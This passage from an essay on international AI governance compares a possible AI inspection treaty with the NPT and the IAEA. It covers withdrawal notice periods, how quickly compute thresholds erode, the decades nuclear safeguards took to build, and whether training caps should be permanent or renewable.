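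The penalty would be weaker against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States has its own designers and money, and its allies control the rest of the supply chain. China would lose imports, but American export controls already block many of them, so it has less to lose. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, cites the American exit from the Iran deal in 2018 to show that a change of president can undo an agreement. He also notes that Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council after Syria broke the chemical weapons ban. No great power has yet faced serious punishment from an inspectorate's parent body.

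A country that left an AI agreement could also move faster than one that left the NPT. North Korea tested a bomb three years and nine months after it left. A country that left an AI agreement with 100,000 chips, the data and the staff could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so the NPT's three months' notice would be long enough for three such runs. The notice would be useful only if inspectors stayed until it expired and kept the chips under camera. A better rule would require the country to surrender or disable its declared chips before leaving. The NPT has no such rule for nuclear material, which is why North Korea could keep its used fuel.

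### How long did the nuclear system take?

Governments founded the IAEA 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, agreed on comprehensive safeguards after about 26 years, and approved the Additional Protocol after 52. The same intervals counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in 2034, 2048 and 2074.

An AI inspection agency that took as long to set up as the IAEA would probably come too late. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a task that takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.5 × 10^22 in 2034, which fifteen of today's chips could do in a month. If it only halved each year, the task would take about 380 chips. An eight-year extrapolation is unreliable, but even the slower rate would put the task within reach of thousands of ordinary companies before such an agency opened. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw,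 Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that AI laboratories can already change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules.

Nuclear inspection developed slowly partly because the Cold War began just as the first proposals appeared and no one had ever designed an international inspectorate. Those obstacles need not recur for AI. An AI agency could draw on fifty years of practice with seals, sampling and managed access, though it would still start in a poor diplomatic climate. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that anyone can rebuild superpower-style treaties in a world with three leading nuclear powers. It sees more promise in agreements on where AI meets nuclear weapons, such as commitments to keep humans in charge of launches. Such agreements are useful, but they don't cover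 the training of ordinary commercial models.

### Permanent or renewable?

Supporters of a permanent AI agreement can argue that companies could prepare for a temporary one to expire. The Iran deal's main limits on enrichment were due to end after 15 years, and its critics said Iran could simply wait. An AI company could also buy chips and improve its algorithms while it waited. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments cap training for five years while chip stocks double and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. When the cap expired, developers would have 32 times as many chips and methods 243 times as efficient, which together would increase their effective computing power nearly 8,000 times. A cap might discourage both the purchases and the research, but suddenly ending a long restriction could still be more dangerous than never having had one. A lapse would also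 break the inspectors' record of where the chips were, and they might never rebuild it.

One argument for a fixed term with renewal is that nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be or whether researchers will learn to control them. Wasil argues that an agreement should allow time for that research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, and should not delay advanced AI for ever. A permanent ban would be hard to justify to people who might have lived longer with the medicines it prevented. Governments are also more willing to sign a treaty that expires, and Italy and West Germany insisted on a fixed term for the NPT. Countries without AI laboratories would have leverage whenever the agreement came up for renewal, which the NPT's weaker members lost when that treaty was extended indefinitely in 1995. They would have more leverage than those members did, because a lapse would free the leading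 powers to race each other as well as releasing weaker countries from their commitments.

Governments would have to be able to change the computing thresholds for AI, because a fixed threshold soon becomes too lenient. The NPT is almost impossible to amend, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has a simpler procedure for its technical lists. After the Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, its members added that family of nerve agents to the list that inspectors watch most closely. The change took effect 27 months after the attack, which was quick for diplomacy. If the computing needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year, it would have fallen about twelvefold in that time. A committee would therefore have to be able to lower an AI threshold within months, and governments dislike giving committees that kind of power.

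A treaty could make the duty to declare chips and admit inspectors permanent, since most arguments for permanence concern inspection. Its caps on training, which most arguments for renewal concern, could expire unless members renewed them. People would accept permanent inspection more readily than a permanent ban, and if the caps lapsed, inspectors could at least detect the start of a race to develop AI.

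The rule for renewing the caps would matter as much as their expiry date. If renewal required both Washington and Beijing to agree, either could end the caps by doing nothing. Governments could reverse that default, as the Iran deal did for UN sanctions, so that the caps continued until both powers voted to lift them. The agreement would then survive neglect, but the country that was behind in AI could hold back the leader indefinitely, and the leader would have to comply or withdraw.
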